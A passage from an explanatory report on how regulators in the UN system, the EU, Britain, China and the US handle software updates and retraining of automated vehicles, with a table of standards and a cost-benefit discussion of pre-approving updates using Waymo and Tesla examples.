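The RXSWIN, or RX software identification number, links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives an example in which the number for steering software begins with "RX79" because Regulation 79 covers steering. An inspector can read the RXSWIN from the car and check it against the approval.

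The RXSWIN, the software identification number used in vehicle type approval, is a better guide to a car's legal status than to its behaviour. Regulation 156 requires a new number only if a change leads to an extension of the type approval or a new approval, so two cars with the same number may run different software. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for each software version, which would avoid this.

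Step 2 comes closest to a search for affected assumptions. If Waymo had followed it before the August release, the priority-vehicle feature might have appeared on a list of things that depended on the predictor. But the list might not have included what the feature's designers had assumed about a car waiting for a school bus.

Retraining creates a new system version, according to a paper on AI in vehicle safety summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The developer then has to verify, validate and assess the new version and release it as a controlled update under Regulation 156.

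A rule that applies only to software updates does not cover operational changes, such as a company moving its cars to a colder city or halving its remote staff. California's list has nearly the opposite gap, since it covers the new city but not the retrained model.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because two international agreements apply, AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

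The version for the 1958 agreement is Regulation 185, and it can't come into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. News reports in June wrongly predicted that the rules would apply within about a month.

The version for the 1998 agreement is a global technical regulation, which binds developers only once a country puts it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) says that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. The June vote therefore did not change American self-certification.

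Both versions require an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a safety case and in-service monitoring. The UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) say the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" after deployment.

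This approach suits changing software better than a single driving test would. The management system has to cover the autonomous system's whole life, so auditors can examine how a company handles updates. An inspector can also check the safety case for assumptions that a change affects, but can find only those the developer wrote down.

The amount of evidence an authority expects may depend partly on the guidance that accompanies the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft from the spring that still needed restructuring before a UN session in September.

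### The European Union, Britain and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's own type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since August 2022, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Under the EU's general type-approval law, a manufacturer must tell the authority about any change to the details the approval is based on, and the authority decides whether the approval needs an extension.

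Even an approved change may not be simple to install in cars already on the road, because national registration laws can also apply. In slides, Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis asked governments to harmonise these laws so that registered vehicles could receive updates that affect their approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, leaves most details, including what happens after an update, to regulations. The Act lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how they drive. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and a company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

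China has the strictest rule on updates. In August 2021, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to add or update automated driving functions through software without approval. A further notice, issued by the ministry and the market regulator in February 2025, requires a company that fixes a defect with an over-the-air update to file a recall plan as well. China's mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721, will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

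| Rules | Who first decides that a change matters? | Approval before release? | Must the developer identify affected assumptions? | Main reports in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Developer | No | No | Crashes and safety defects |
| California | The DMV, through its list of seven changes | For those seven | Not explicitly, but it must update the safety case | Crashes, defects, mileage, immobilised vehicles and police notices |
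| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturer, using assessed procedures | If the update affects an approval | It must identify dependent systems | Update records for the authority |
| UN Regulation 185 (not before late January 2027) | Manufacturer, with an audited management system | Yes for the vehicle type, and for updates that affect its approval | Not explicitly, but it must have a safety case | Critical and significant occurrences |
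| EU | Manufacturer, then the authority | If the change affects the approval | As under Regulation 156 | Safety-relevant occurrences |
| Britain | Regulations to come | Yes for the vehicle; regulations to come for updates | Regulations to come | Regulations to come |
| China | The ministry | Yes, for automated driving functions | No explicit duty in the 2021 rule | Defects, through recalls |

### What the technical standards ask for

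Five technical documents cover modifications in more detail. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262.

| Document | Subject | After a modification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Analyse the impact of each change before accepting it, and repeat the affected safety work |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault, for example when low sun dazzles a camera | Watch for newly discovered hazards in service, and reassess the risk |
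| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Analyse the safety impact, and update the safety case and its SPIs where necessary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Monitor AI components in service, and repeat the affected parts of their safety work after retraining |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of automated driving systems | Keep the evidence for safety valid while the vehicle is in service |

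All five are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. California comes close to requiring them, because a safety case there must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function and AI safety "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices". ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover these three subjects. A company could use other methods, but it would have to persuade the DMV that they were as good.

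Regulation 156 also has a voluntary counterpart, ISO 24089. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names it as the closest standard to the regulation.

### Should regulators approve updates in advance?

Waymo's school bus fault and Tesla's braking fault reached public roads in releases that no regulator had to approve. A good reviewer might have asked Waymo which older features used the new predictions, or asked Tesla whether it had tested a car that had just woken from Sentry Mode.

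However, reviewers depend heavily on what the developer shows them. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before it carried passengers, but its review didn't uncover Boeing's outdated assumption about MCAS.

Approval also takes time. California's DMV has 30 business days, or about six weeks, just to tell a company whether its application is complete. If a regulator had taken that long to approve Waymo's school bus hotfix, the cars would have received about eight more citations, assuming two million miles a week and one related citation every 1.5 million miles. But if the regulator had also reviewed the August release and caught the fault, it would have prevented all 12 citations that the cars actually received.

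Reviewing both releases would have reduced the expected number of citations only if the reviewer had more than a 40% chance of catching the fault, since 0.4 × 12 = 0.6 × 8. A chance that high seems optimistic for a fault that appeared only when a car had already stopped in a particular position near a bus.

This calculation assumes that the cars keep driving as usual while the fix is pending, but they don't have to. Waymo began keeping its cars off flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, and Tesla restored older software within hours. A regulator could allow both responses without prior approval, because neither puts untested software on the road. But restoring an old version requires its assumptions to still hold, and they may not if the sensors or the service area have changed since.

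Amazon needed FAA approval for a fix to its delivery drones, and nearly eight weeks passed between the pause in deliveries and that approval. Amazon presumably spent some of that time on engineering. It lost business during the wait, but no customer was exposed to the old software.

Slow approvals also give companies a reason to combine changes into larger releases. A release with 12 changes contains 66 pairs that might interact, and if something goes wrong, engineers have 12 changes to investigate instead of one. California's rules encourage prompt updates in one respect, because a manufacturer must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available validated updates.

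Large releases have advantages. A reviewer who received all four changes in the ladder example together could have seen that they used up the whole margin. Each version would also build up a longer record. At four million miles a week, a fleet with one release a year would drive 208 million miles on each version, more than eight times as far as with a release every six weeks.

Prior approval is easier to justify for an expansion than for a fix. If a company has to wait six weeks to enter a new city, it loses money but nobody there faces a new risk from its cars, whereas delaying a fix can leave a known fault on the road. A regulator could let companies release urgent fixes at once and report them the same day, but it would need to define "fix" narrowly because a fix can change other behavior too. Waymo's update for freeway construction zones repaired a real fault, but it also changed which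 hazards the cars try hardest to avoid, which could make another old assumption false.
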